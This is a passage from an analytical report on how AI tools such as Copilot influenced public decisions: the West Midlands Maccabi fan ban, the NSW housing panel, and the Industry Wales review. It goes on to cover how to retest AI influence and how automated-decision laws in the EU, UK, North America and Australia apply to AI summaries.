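In the 24 October report, the force stated that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. The group received this claim eight days after first advising the ban, so the claim can't explain that advice. It could have mattered on 24 October, when the group was supposed to reconsider the whole issue, though it gave only an opponent and a date, and nothing about how the fans had behaved.

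Craig Guildford, the chief constable, gave MPs two wrong explanations for the match. On 1 December he attributed it to "social media scraping", and when an MP suggested somebody had done an AI search, he replied, "No, not at all." On 6 January he told them that the force did not use AI and an officer had found the match through Google after the usual police system turned up nothing. The committee's chair asked whether he meant Google's AI function, and he said he had been told it was just a Google search. Birmingham Live's *West Midlands police chief's second apology to MPs in full* (2026) prints these exchanges and his letter correcting his answers. He wrote that he had learned the match came from Microsoft Copilot only on the Friday after his second appearance.

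Cooke's inspectors got a clearer answer from someone else in the force, who told them that the match came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination". The Home Affairs Committee later saw evidence that this use of Copilot was unauthorised and that staff had not at first told Guildford about it. The committee accepted that he had not meant to mislead MPs, but criticised him for not finding out about the use, which people within the force had disclosed by 6 January. His denials were probably sincere, but they were worthless as evidence because a chief constable cannot know what a colleague typed into a search box unless somebody checks.

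### Confirmation bias, and what Copilot added to it

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the 24 October report and attributed only the West Ham match to AI. Most of the others exaggerated the disorder in Amsterdam or the fans' part in it, and people make mistakes like these without AI. The force wrote that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into the river. Dutch police told the inspectors about one person in a canal, a Maccabi supporter apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. The force also wrote that 5,000 officers had been deployed, but the Dutch commanders said they had used 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. Guildford later called the 5,000 a "professional assumption".

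Cooke's main finding was that confirmation bias, the tendency to give too much weight to evidence that supports what one already believes, affected both the force's preferred option and how strongly officers argued for it. He found no evidence that antisemitism played a part. He also criticised the force for preparing the written report without its intelligence lead, which meant that nobody properly validated all the material in it.

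The Home Affairs Committee went further on AI, having seen confidential evidence that a Copilot query produced some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam as well as the West Ham match. It also found that results from an AI search had gone into the letter of 10 October, six days before the group advised the ban. The two accounts don't really conflict, because Cooke had warned in January that new information was still arriving and his views might change. If the committee is right, false AI output reached the group in time to affect the original advice.

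Confirmation bias and the use of AI are compatible explanations. An officer who already thinks the visiting fans are dangerous is more likely to ask Copilot about their violence than about their good behaviour, and less likely to check an answer that fits that view. Copilot may have supplied details for a conclusion the force had already reached.

The dates give some support to this reading, since the force's preference for having no away fans seems to have come before the first document known to contain Copilot's errors. Minutes of the 7 October meeting, quoted in West Midlands Police (2026), record a judgement made "in absence of intelligence, based on conversations". The next day, the commander in overall charge wrote to recommend that the group review whether away fans should attend. On 9 October the group's chair asked for a "slightly more clear rationale" for the force's preference,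 and the letter with the AI material was the reply.

Somebody may still have searched with Copilot before 7 October, and the results could have shaped the preference without appearing in the briefing. Cooke wrote that the errors would have been in the commanders' minds on 16 October, although the briefing that day repeated none of them. The date of the search would help settle this, but Cooke's letter doesn't give it. An audit log would normally have kept the date until April 2026 if the search went through one of the force's own accounts, but it may not have, since the use was unauthorised.

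Missing human records caused as much trouble as missing AI records. Nobody recorded the video call with Dutch police on 1 October. The officer who attended wrote notes by hand, turned them into an email and threw the notes away. Cooke could not establish what the Dutch had said or how the officer had understood it. An investigator may therefore be unable to tell whether a false claim about Amsterdam came from the Dutch police, the officer's memory or Copilot. A complete log of Copilot prompts would not fully solve this, because the investigator also needs to know what other people had told the officers.

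Otherwise, the surviving evidence was unusually good, and there was far more of it than most benefit appeals would leave. Cooke had about 200 documents, 20 interviews, and recordings of both spoken briefings, so he could show that the errors were in the written documents and mostly absent from the meetings.

The police conduct watchdog, the IOPC, has since examined more than 600 pieces of evidence. In August 2026 it announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to help keep it out of briefings. At that point the watchdog had not decided whether anyone had a case to answer. It says the 24 October report "underpinned" the decision to ban the fans, but the original advice was already eight days old, so this can only be true of that day's reconsideration of the ban.

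Cooke's successor published the full inspection in September. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), it repeats the finding about Copilot and makes 36 recommendations besides calling for a government review. It recommends that chief constables apply strong quality checks to any intelligence product or risk assessment made with AI, and that new guidance tell event organisers and members of advisory groups to declare their use of AI and have a person verify the output. West Midlands Police has barred AI from similar intelligence work. A declaration would have prevented weeks of confusion over the West Ham match, but somebody would still have had to check the report against the Dutch documents to catch the seven other errors.

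### The Duncan Review of housing decisions in New South Wales

In New South Wales, developers can ask the Housing Delivery Authority, a panel of three senior officials, to have a large housing project assessed by the state instead of the local council. The panel recommends projects to the planning minister, who decides whether to declare them eligible for state assessment. Each declared project is fully assessed later. Planning department staff prepare a report on every proposal for the panel.

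On 31 October 2025, the department learned that someone was using unauthorised AI software to help produce these reports. The state's opposition leader, Sloane, and shadow planning minister, Farlow, said the user was a senior planning official. The department's secretary heard about it on 18 November and the minister on 20 November. The minister asked for an independent review, which the government published on Christmas Eve, according to iTnews' *NSW Housing Development Authority largely cleared on shadow AI use*. By then the *Sydney Morning Herald* had reported that the tool had helped to "fast-track" hundreds of proposals.

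The reviewer was Peter Duncan, a former chief executive of several public bodies. *Independent Process Review of the Housing Delivery Authority* (Duncan, 2025) describes a check that went further than anything in the West Midlands case. The panel had been due to consider 43 proposals on 20 November and already had reports on them that staff had prepared with the software. The department postponed the meeting. It held back one proposal for unrelated reasons. For the other 42, its staff re-entered by hand any data that the software would have put in, then checked whether the department's recommendation was still correct. They found no errors from the software and changed none of the recommendations, which went to the panel in December.

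Duncan also examined a sample of 30 earlier reports, along with the panel's minutes and the briefings to the minister. The sample included successful and failed proposals, city and regional sites, and cases where the minister had not followed the panel's advice. He found no obvious errors. The department checked the same 30 and found none either, which brought the number of reports it had checked to 72. Duncan concluded that the risk of errors from the software was low and that the panel's decision-making could be relied on.

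Duncan had less evidence about the software itself. The people with access to it worked in the Panels and Housing Delivery team. He did not interview the team's executive director because, he explained, the review had to stay separate from other processes then under way. Those presumably included any into individual conduct, which his terms of reference excluded. None of the eight people he did interview is listed as a member of that team. They included all three panel members and the department's head of information security. They had apparently not known that anyone was using the software, so they could describe how the reports were supposed to be made, but not what the user had asked the software to do or how much of its output the user had corrected. Duncan's list of documents includes a departmental summary of how staff used the software, but no prompts, outputs or logs.

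Duncan also sits on the board of Infrastructure NSW, whose chief executive is one of the three panel members. The review discloses this in an appendix, and nothing suggests that the connection affected his findings. Still, a government that wants an outsider to clear a panel would do better to choose someone with no ties to the panel's members.

### Did the software make assessments?

Duncan places the software at the "simple end of the AI spectrum" and states that it made no decisions or recommendations, undertook no assessments and authored no content. The review's own list of its tasks makes the last two claims hard to accept. The software:

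- extracted and summarised content from councils' public web pages
- answered staff questions about development applications
- formatted addresses
- summarised the decisions in meeting minutes
- summarised the sentiments in submissions about development applications, and rated how positive they were from 0 to 5

Formatting an address is clerical work, but a summary is new text, and whoever writes it decides what to leave out. Rating a submission is an assessment. If a resident welcomes new flats but objects to the building's height and the lack of parking, one reader might give the letter a 3 and another a 1, and neither could prove the other wrong.

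Duncan is right in the narrower sense that the software didn't judge whether a proposal met the panel's criteria. Planning staff wrote that advice themselves, after receiving a template that already contained the collated information. But the software could have influenced them through that template. A planner who first sees that the public rated a scheme 1 out of 5 may approach it differently from one who reads the letters. Duncan calls the earlier stage "quantitative", which makes the ratings sound more like measurements than they are. He doesn't establish whether they appeared in the reports that the panel read.

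The review takes its task list from an assessment by cybersecurity specialists. According to an appendix, they had only "medium confidence" in it, but the main text omits this qualification. The review's conclusion that the software was merely an administrative aid depends on the list being complete.

Re-entering data by hand was a good way to find a wrong address or zoning rule, but a poor way to test a summary or a rating, which has no single correct value to copy from the source. Testing those would have required someone to read the original submissions and rate them without seeing the software's scores, and Duncan doesn't mention anyone doing so. He nevertheless concludes in his appendix that there appeared to be no "bias or influence". His evidence supports that conclusion much less well than it supports the absence of obvious factual errors.

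### Proposals that failed

Duncan's other reason for calm was that the later assessment would very probably catch any mistake. That protects the public if the panel lets a bad project through, but it doesn't help a developer whose good project the panel turned away, because a rejected proposal never reaches the later stage. By 24 November 2025 the panel had considered 584 proposals and the minister had declared 289 of them, so this gap was potentially large. Duncan evidently noticed it, since he recommended that the department check every report on an unsuccessful proposal prepared with the software and find a way to reconsider any proposal affected by a material error.

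The NSW Department of Planning, Housing and Infrastructure's *Summary of Housing Delivery Authority 12 Month Review* (29 April 2026) reports that the department has done this and "confirmed no material errors exist". It doesn't state how many proposals staff checked, how they checked them (for example, by rereading the submissions or comparing addresses), or how they decided that an error was not material. The department had itself recommended against many of these projects, so an outside check of even 30 would have been more persuasive than its own check of all of them.

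Duncan also suggested that the department consider authorised software for the same work, and the department is now considering its existing approved AI tools. Using approved tools would fix the security problem and probably leave better logs, but it would not settle whether a positivity score belongs in a planner's template. The Audit Office of NSW's *Housing Delivery Authority* describes a planned audit of the panel's governance and decisions, including the department's part in them. That audit could cover the question of the score.

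### Industry Wales and the 28 interviews

Industry Wales was a publicly funded body that ran forums for aerospace, car making and other industries. The Welsh Government commissioned a review of the body, told it in January 2025 to expect closure and announced the decision that October. It was due to stop work on 31 March 2026. That month its chair, Keith Ridgway, told a committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, that the unpublished review had used Copilot to evaluate 28 interviews.

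This account comes from The Daily Perspective's *Welsh Government Reveals AI Tool Decided Fate of State-Owned Body* (2026), which an AI persona wrote for a news site that has since closed. The article is much weaker evidence than an inspector's letter, and its headline is overstated, since nothing in the text shows that Copilot decided anything.

According to the article, the government said Copilot had only transcribed the interviews and grouped comments into common themes, and that officials did the detailed analysis. Ridgway objected that the interviews supported scaling the body back but not closing it. He said many interviewees wanted an organisation specific to Wales, and that this was missing from the conclusions. He thought the findings should have gone back to his board for checking. He chaired the body facing closure, so he had an obvious interest in a different result, but he was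 also well placed to notice a missing theme.

Grouping comments can change what a set of interviews appears to show, even if every quotation is accurate. Suppose 15 of the 28 people favour keeping a Welsh body, but five mention local knowledge, five the forums and five access to ministers. Software that sorts these comments into three themes could make majority support look like three minor points, as could a human analyst. Officials would probably notice this if they returned to the transcripts, but might not if they worked from the list of themes.

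Copilot might equally have grouped the comments well, and the government had other reasons to be concerned about Industry Wales. The auditor general had found accounting irregularities there, including a breach of procurement rules. The article doesn't describe any attempt to reanalyse the interviews without Copilot.

### How the AI use came to light

All three cases became known because a person disclosed the use or complained about it. In Birmingham, an interviewee said Copilot had been used. In New South Wales, somebody alerted the department, and the Welsh review apparently mentioned Copilot in its own text. The Birmingham case might never have become public if Copilot had invented something harder to check than a football match. A slightly slanted summary of the Dutch reports, for example, would have been more relevant to the ban and much harder to notice.

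Known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often AI affects decisions, because they over-represent spectacular errors, political rows and colleagues willing to speak up. They are also weak evidence of the quality of AI assistance in general, because inquiries are not held when an AI summary helps an official find the right answer.

The Welsh review was the most open about its use of AI, but that openness did not lead anyone to test the AI's effect. Ridgway knew where to direct his complaint because the review had disclosed its use of AI. Checking whether he was right would have required the transcripts, Copilot's list of themes and a second analysis to compare with that list.

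### What redoing the work can prove

Redoing work without AI is the most direct test of influence available after a decision. It is meant to recover D₀, the decision the same official would have made unaided, but it can't do so exactly because the official now knows the first result, time has passed, and a different person may be doing the work. The New South Wales check shows how much the test depends on how an institution carries it out.

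The 42 unchanged recommendations are good evidence that wrong data entries had not determined the department's position on those proposals. But the staff who checked them worked for the department and knew what it had recommended. They asked whether each recommendation was still correct, which made it easier to confirm the earlier answer than if they had asked what to recommend. Duncan doesn't describe anyone rewriting the planning advice, which staff had already drafted with the software's template in front of them. Any influence the template had on that advice would have survived the check.

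The absence of any change is slightly surprising. Planners who judge proposals independently should disagree now and then, with or without AI. If two planners would disagree on one proposal in ten, the chance of no disagreement in 42 is 0.9⁴², or about 1%. At one in fifty, the chance is about 43%. So either nearly all the proposals were clear-cut or the staff were mostly confirming earlier work. Both are plausible, and we can't distinguish between them from the published figures.

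By the same arithmetic, a check of 42 proposals could miss rare changes. If the software had changed one recommendation in fifty, and the check would have detected every change, there would still be a 43% chance of finding none. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the department would have needed to redo about 150 proposals.

A changed result would also have been hard to interpret. Suppose Mrs Pell's agency has new officers redo 2,000 appeals that were decided with AI summaries, using only the files, and they reach a different result in 240, or 12%. Some of those differences are ordinary disagreement between officers. The agency can estimate how many by having new officers redo 2,000 similar appeals from before the tool arrived. If 140 of those change, or 7%, ordinary disagreement accounts for about 7 of the 12 percentage points, and the AI may account for the other 5. With only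 200 appeals in each group, the same 5-point difference could easily be due to chance.

The new officers should not know the original results or see any of the AI text, including in notes that colleagues wrote after reading it. They should work from the original evidence. For the housing panel, that would mean giving planners the developers' forms and the public's letters and asking for fresh advice. This takes much longer than re-entering data, so it would be reasonable to do it only for a sample and use the quicker check for everything else. The sample should include refusals as well as approvals.

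Wales would be a fairly easy place to try it if the interview transcripts survive. Two analysts who know nothing of the review could each sort the comments from all 28 interviews into themes by hand. If they agreed on a theme that Copilot had missed, Ridgway's complaint would look much stronger. If they differed from each other as much as from Copilot, the interviews were probably open to several readings. Neither result would show whether ministers would have kept Industry Wales open, since they may have relied on the auditor general's findings.

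Nobody could convincingly redo the West Midlands decision, because there was only one and any experienced commander in Britain now knows how it turned out. An investigator could instead remove every claim that came from Copilot and examine what was left. Much would remain, including intelligence that some people in Birmingham had called on others to "arm themselves" before the match, and a remark by Dutch police that they would never want Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again. The investigator could then judge whether the advice was defensible without the false claims, but not whether the officers would still have given it, because people sometimes recommend things on weak evidence and hold back on strong evidence.

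Redoing the work can help the person affected even if it proves nothing about AI. If a new officer reads the file, finds the phone call on page 61 and allows the appeal, Mrs Pell gets her payment back whether the first mistake was Copilot's or the caseworker's.

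## Whether laws on automated decisions cover drafting and summarising

An inquiry into Mrs Pell's refusal is unlikely, but she might still learn about the AI summary if the law treated the refusal as an automated decision. Laws on automated decisions often require an agency to tell people about the software and let them contest the result. But legislators mostly wrote these laws with scoring systems in mind, and the wording fits a summary awkwardly.

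To compare the laws, suppose the senior officer refuses the appeal after reading a Copilot summary that omits the phone call. Under several of these laws, whether her decision is covered depends on whether she also read the file.

### Europe's rule on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. National law can authorise such decisions if it includes safeguards. Stopping a disability payment has a legal effect, so whether Article 22 covers Mrs Pell's case depends on whether the decision was based solely on automated processing. If the officer reads the file and makes up her own mind, Article 22 doesn't apply, even if she started with the AI summary.

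A person's signature alone may not be enough to take a decision outside the laws on automated decisions. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had dismissed several drivers by automated decision, although its employees had taken part. The court considered the employees' role little more than symbolic, and Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge they had.

Later that year, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, applied Article 22 to an earlier stage of a decision. Lawyers usually call the case SCHUFA, after the German credit agency that calculated how likely people were to repay a loan and sold the scores to banks. The banks made the final decisions, but a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", according to a passage quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. The court ruled that the score was itself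 an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* adds that this held even if people at the bank were involved.

The court also worried about a gap in protection (Verfassungsblog, 2023). People subject to an automated decision are entitled to meaningful information about its logic. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the bank could not have explained it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Mrs Pell faces a similar gap, because the officer can explain why she refused the appeal but not why the summary left out the phone call.

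Even so, a court would have to read SCHUFA very broadly for it to cover a summary. A low credit score points towards refusal, so a court can ask how often banks follow it, but it cannot ask this about a summary that recommends nothing. The judgment applies much more naturally to AI recommendations, such as the draft rulings that Nevada's system produces for unemployment appeals.

A high rate of agreement with a tool's recommendations can also mislead. Suppose the tool recommends the right result in 950 of 1,000 appeals. An officer who checks every file carefully will agree with it 950 times, and one who checks nothing will agree 1,000 times. To tell them apart, a court would need to know what each officer did with the 50 wrong recommendations.

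### The AI Act's exceptions for preparatory work

The EU's AI Act classifies a tool mainly by its intended purpose. Its high-risk list includes tools for assessing whether someone qualifies for essential public benefits, which are therefore subject to duties on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement doesn't change a tool's purpose, so a provider can't avoid the high-risk category just by requiring a person to sign. The officer's role therefore matters much less under the AI Act than under Article 22, where it is decisive.

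Article 6(3) exempts a listed tool in four situations. The tool may perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of completed human work, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, or do preparatory work for an assessment. None of these exceptions is available if the tool profiles people, for example by evaluating their health or reliability. The Commission's examples suggest the following results for Mrs Pell's appeal:

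| What the tool is meant to do | Closest exception | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Sort her documents into fixed folders | Narrow procedural task | Exempt |
| Find the rule on missed assessments | Preparatory task | Exempt |
| Polish the officer's finished letter | Improving completed work | Exempt if the outcome and her rights stay the same |
| Summarise her file | Preparatory task | Probably high-risk |
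| Recommend refusal | None | High-risk |

Summarising is the hardest task to classify. A provider could argue that a summary comes before the assessment and only organises the material, like the indexing and searching that the Act's preamble treats as preparatory. But the Commission exempts a tool that finds legal rules for benefits officials because it doesn't analyse or evaluate the concrete case, whereas a summary of Mrs Pell's file deals only with her case. The Commission also denies the procedural exception to tools that label material as "useful" or "less useful", and a summariser makes a similar selection whenever it keeps one fact and drops another.

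The agency could not avoid the rules by dividing the work among several tools. If their combined output materially influences the decision, the Commission would treat them as one system. Transcription might be exempt on its own but lose the exemption in a package that also summarises the hearing and recommends a result.

Copilot raises a further problem because its maker sells it for almost any office task. Under the draft, the European Commission would treat a general-purpose tool as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promoted them. If the provider did exclude them properly but an agency still set the tool up to assess benefit claims, the agency could take on the provider's duties. These rules don't clearly cover a caseworker who uses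 a chatbot on her phone without telling anyone.

The duties also do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for these high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A tool already in service by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency that introduced a summariser this year could therefore have more than three years before the rules apply to it. Once they do, the agency will have to tell people when it uses a high-risk tool to make, or help make, decisions about them. That would include Mrs Pell if the Commission's narrow reading of the exceptions prevails.

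The interpretation in the guidelines may not prevail, because they are still a draft and even the final version will not bind courts. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) predicts that the Commission will adopt the final version by the end of 2026. Providers also decide for themselves whether an exception applies, though they must document their reasoning and authorities can ask to see it.

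### Labels for AI text

The AI Act's labelling rules, in Article 50, have applied since 2 August 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), providers must mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Providers whose tools were already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The European Commission explains that the duty does not cover tools that only assist with standard editing. Copilot could therefore tidy the caseworker's paragraph without marking it, but a summary it wrote from scratch would probably need a mark. The marking requirement does not oblige the agency to tell Mrs Pell anything.

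Article 50 also requires publishers to tell readers about AI text, but only if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. This rule doesn't cover a private refusal letter. It could cover a ministry's web page about disability payments because, according to Greenberg Traurig, the Commission's draft guidelines counted public administration as a matter of public interest.

The ministry could still avoid the disclosure by relying on an exception. The Act, as Pinsent Masons quotes it, exempts text that has undergone "human review or editorial control" if someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Someone is responsible for almost every government page, so a broad reading of the exception would remove most of the duty to disclose. Greenberg Traurig reports that the exception is narrow under the draft guidelines.

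### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, in force since February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. An agency that makes a significant decision this way must tell the person about it and let them comment, contest the result and get a human to intervene. The Act allows more automated decisions than the old law, but keeps tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as Mrs Pell's medical details.

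The data protection regulator's guidance on AI explains what counts as meaningful review. A reviewer needs the authority and competence to disagree with the system, and should weigh other evidence as well as its output. An officer who reads the file and then the summary would pass this test, but one who approves whatever Copilot recommends would fail it.

The officer who reads only the summary is harder to classify. She thinks about the case, applies the rule and has the power to allow the appeal, so a court might well find her involvement meaningful. Yet she can't weigh a phone call that the summary left out. The new wording covers rubber-stamping better than "solely" does, but it probably doesn't cover an officer who reasons carefully from an incomplete summary. It also puts Mrs Pell in a difficult position, because only the agency knows what the officer read.

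### Tests in North America and Australia

American federal agencies follow M-25-21, a memo the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It classes AI as high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a legal or otherwise significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Agencies must then take precautions such as testing the tool before use, assessing its impact and giving people a way to appeal.

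An output can be a principal basis without being the only one, so the memo covers more decisions than a "solely" test would. The summary was probably a principal basis for the refusal if the officer relied on it for her view of the facts, but probably not if she read the whole file. Copilot's draft of a letter explaining a decision she had already made would fall outside the test. However, an agency has to classify a tool before using it, so it would have to predict whether hundreds of officers will rely on the summaries or read the whole files.

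In 2025 Texas passed SB 1964, which sets extra requirements for its public bodies when they use AI designed to be a controlling factor in decisions about government services. An output can be a controlling factor if it could change the result, as the summary in Mrs Pell's case could. But the law exempts tools intended for preparatory or narrow procedural tasks, much as the AI Act does. A Texas agency could plausibly call its summariser preparatory and avoid the extra requirements.

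Canada's test is the broadest of these. The federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers" in administrative decisions about clients. The government's guide to generative AI gives summarising a client's data as an example, because a summary can affect how an officer views a case. The directive would cover Mrs Pell's summary whether or not the officer read the file.

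Under the directive, a department must assess a system's impact before using it, and its duties to give notice and explanations increase with the impact level. The directive is government policy, so a breach doesn't automatically make a decision unlawful. Departments may also disagree about where assistance begins. If the AI summarised or assessed the McMaster scientist's job duties, the immigration department's distinction between supporting decisions and supporting "application processing" is hard to reconcile with the guide.

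Australia's new privacy rule takes effect on 10 December 2026. It applies when an organisation has arranged for a computer program to use a person's information to make a decision that could significantly affect them, or to do something "substantially and directly related to making" such a decision. The rule covers federal agencies as well as private companies, because the principles that contain it bind both. The Daily Perspective's *Government Gets AI Head Start Before Private Sector Must Disclose It* (2026), another article by an AI persona, wrongly presents it as a duty on private companies alone.

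A summary that the officer relies on seems directly related to the decision, so a summariser that the agency built for appeals would very likely be covered. If the agency only bought Copilot licences and a caseworker decided to use it to summarise appeals, it is less clear that the agency "arranged" for this. Even when a use is covered, the agency only has to describe that kind of use in its general privacy policy. Mrs Pell could learn from the policy that software helps with some decisions, but not whether it helped with the decision in her case.

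### The duty to decide and to consider the evidence

General administrative law applies to any official who uses a legal power, regardless of how much of the work is automated. Courts have begun to apply it to computer-assisted decisions.

One of the oldest requirements of administrative law is that the person with the power to decide must make the decision. In *Pintarich*, a 2018 case in Australia's Federal Court, a tax officer had used a template system to produce a letter that appeared to promise a taxpayer he would owe no more interest if he paid a lump sum. Most of the judges held that the letter was not a decision, because nobody had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive the interest, so the taxpayer could not rely on it. Although the rule is meant to ensure that people make the decisions, it could also harm Mrs Pell. If Copilot mistakenly drafted a letter allowing her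 appeal, she could lose for the same reason.

A Canadian court addressed AI assistance more directly in *Haghshenas* (2023). Canada had refused an Iranian man a work permit, and he argued that software called Chinook had made the decision. The judge accepted that AI had assembled some of the input but found that a visa officer had made the decision. He would judge the refusal by whether it was reasonable, regardless of any use of AI. This approach closely resembles the signatory view. It works well when the file reveals the mistake, but a judge who reads a sensible refusal letter may see no reason to look for a missing phone call.

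An official must also consider whatever the law makes relevant. The most useful precedent for AI summaries is *Peko-Wallsend*, which the High Court of Australia decided in 1986. A minister had to decide whether to grant land to Aboriginal owners. A mining company had told previous ministers that an official report gave the wrong location for its uranium deposit, but the department's briefing didn't mention this. The court held that the minister's decision was invalid. The chief justice explained that a minister who relies entirely on a summary that omits an important fact has failed to consider that fact.

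By the same reasoning, Mrs Pell could challenge a refusal that ignored her phone call, and she would not have to prove that Copilot was involved in writing the summary. But she would have to discover the omission and show that the call mattered enough to affect the lawfulness of the decision.

The reasons an agency gives must also be the real ones. In *Ermakov* (1996), a London council refused to house a family, and the Court of Appeal would not let it replace the reasons in its letter with quite different ones it later offered the court. This matters when an assistant drafts a letter after the decision, a use that most laws on automated decisions do not cover. Suppose the officer refuses the appeal because she believes Mrs Pell never rang, and Copilot adds to the refusal letter that the hospital letter was unconvincing. The AI has not influenced the decision, but the refusal letter gives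 a reason the officer never had, and Mrs Pell may spend her next appeal answering it.

### The legal opinion on Britain's asylum tools

Three barristers applied these principles to the Home Office's interview summariser and policy search tool in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion for the campaign group Open Rights Group. The opinion is not a court ruling. The barristers did not think that caseworkers had handed their decisions over to AI, since the tools appeared to be aids and a person still decided. They also did not consider AI in asylum work unlawful in itself.

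The barristers' main concern is relevant evidence. A caseworker has to consider the claimant's testimony and the information about conditions in the claimant's country, and in their view it isn't enough for a tool to have processed them. The summary causes no legal problem if the caseworker reads all the source material, but her decision may be unlawful if she relies on a summary that has filtered out something important. Under the opinion, as under most of the statutory tests, the answer depends on what somebody actually read.

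English law requires a public body to take reasonable steps to inform itself, which lawyers call the *Tameside* duty after a 1976 case. The barristers argue that this duty applies to the Home Office before any caseworker opens a file. They say the department should measure how often the tools' output is wrong, whether it makes decisions worse and whether it is biased. It should also consider alternatives and keep monitoring the tools after launch. One alternative they suggest is software that indexes a transcript, for example by listing the paragraphs in which the claimant describes torture, so that caseworkers read the original words. The duty is promising because a court could enforce it without working out what happened in any single case.

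The barristers' boldest claim is that fairness entitles asylum seekers to know when AI is used in their claims and to receive the summaries. They draw an analogy with cases about disclosure in other settings, so a court could disagree. The summary restates the claimant's own account, which answers a possible Home Office objection that officials don't normally show applicants every internal note. The barristers are less concerned about a judge using AI to summarise long correspondence before a hearing, because the parties can point out anything the summary missed.

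Data protection law gives claimants another argument, whether or not the decision was solely automated. A summary of someone's interview is personal data, so it must be accurate, and the person can normally ask to see it and have mistakes corrected. The law has an exemption for immigration control, but the barristers could not see how it would apply here. Mrs Pell would have the same rights over a summary of her file, but to use them she would first need to suspect that the summary existed.

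The Home Office had already explained why it didn't plan to tell asylum seekers about the summariser. In a reply that the opinion quotes, it called the tool an additional aid that does not replace the caseworker's review of the full transcript. That answers the concern about relevant evidence if caseworkers read all of it, which the department has not shown. It answers the concern about fairness less well, because a claimant's correction could help even a caseworker who had read the transcript.

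The government's later answers have not dealt with the argument in any detail. According to Open Rights Group, the department responded to a parliamentary question in April 2026 by confirming that it had not followed the principles of the government's *AI Playbook* and referring to the pilots. The Playbook came out in February 2025, before either tool's full rollout. The failure to follow it is embarrassing but may not be decisive, because the barristers doubted that a court would enforce the Playbook as a whole.

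### How high the threshold should be

The strongest case for a high threshold is similar to the case against recording every use. AI is part of so much ordinary work that, with a low threshold, nearly every letter would carry a notice and readers would soon ignore it. Heavy duties could also discourage agencies from adopting good tools. If an agency had to complete a long assessment first, it might never get an assistant like the one the Los Angeles researchers tested.

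Compliance can also cost more than legislators expect. The EU delayed its rules for high-risk AI, explaining that technical standards and national authorities were not ready and that keeping the original date could raise costs significantly. It also simplified registration for tools that qualify for an exception. These are good reasons to give agencies time and clear standards, but not to assume that a case summary is harmless.

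A high threshold also encourages token review. If a human signature takes a decision outside the law, an agency can add a signatory without giving them time to check anything. The evidence on automation bias suggests that such a signature will often protect people less than the law assumes. The agency also normally decides whether its own officers were meaningfully involved, so the people affected may never learn that this was open to question.

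A better dividing line may be what the tool does with the evidence. The Commission's draft comes close to this by distinguishing general legal information from an analysis of a particular case. Suppose AI helps with 9,000 of an agency's 10,000 appeals, but only 2,000 involve an AI summary or recommendation about the claimant. The agency could tell those 2,000 people and leave out the 7,000 whose letters only had their grammar corrected. It would not need to prove what each officer read. There would be far fewer difficult cases, though some would remain because a "grammar" edit can remove the word "perhaps".

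The threshold can also differ between duties. Adding a sentence to Mrs Pell's letter and offering her a copy of the summary would take little work, so a law could require both whenever AI summarises a claimant's evidence. A full impact assessment takes much more work, so a law could reasonably require one only for tools that an agency routinely uses in consequential decisions.

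## What public registers and records requests reveal

If no law makes the agency tell Mrs Pell about the AI summary, she can still look for the tool in an algorithmic register, a public list of the algorithmic and AI systems that public bodies use. She or a journalist can also request the agency's records. A register might show that the agency has a summariser, but only records from her own case could show that the caseworker used it and that it missed the phone call.

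### What registers list

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government bodies to publish a record of any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public, or that deals with the public directly. Copilot falls outside the standard if officials use it only to tidy emails, but arguably falls inside if they use it to summarise benefit appeals. The department has to judge whether the influence is significant, usually without having measured it.

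Open Rights Group found that neither of the Home Office's two asylum tools was in the register in October 2026. These tools are a good test of the register because each has a name and a single purpose, and caseworkers across the asylum system have both. The Home Office could argue that the tools only assist caseworkers and don't significantly influence decisions. But if a tool that selects evidence for asylum decisions can stay out of the register, a tool that occasionally summarises a benefit file in Word is even less likely to appear.

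Campaigners had to gather the information in other ways. Between March and August 2026, two MPs working with the group tabled eleven written questions and sent the minister two letters, and the group drew on six replies to freedom of information requests. It still didn't get the instructions that control how the summariser works, and the data protection assessments it received were partly redacted. The answers conflicted on what training caseworkers had received. A register entry would have settled some of the basic facts with far less effort.

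American federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses. The 2020 executive order that created the inventories exempted AI embedded in common commercial products, and gave word processors as an example. An assistant inside Word fits that description closely. Agencies have since listed some general chatbots, so the exemption hasn't kept out every office tool. The 2024 inventory had more than 1,700 entries, but that total is a poor guide to how much AI contributes to decisions, because one entry may cover a tool with ten users or one with 30,000.

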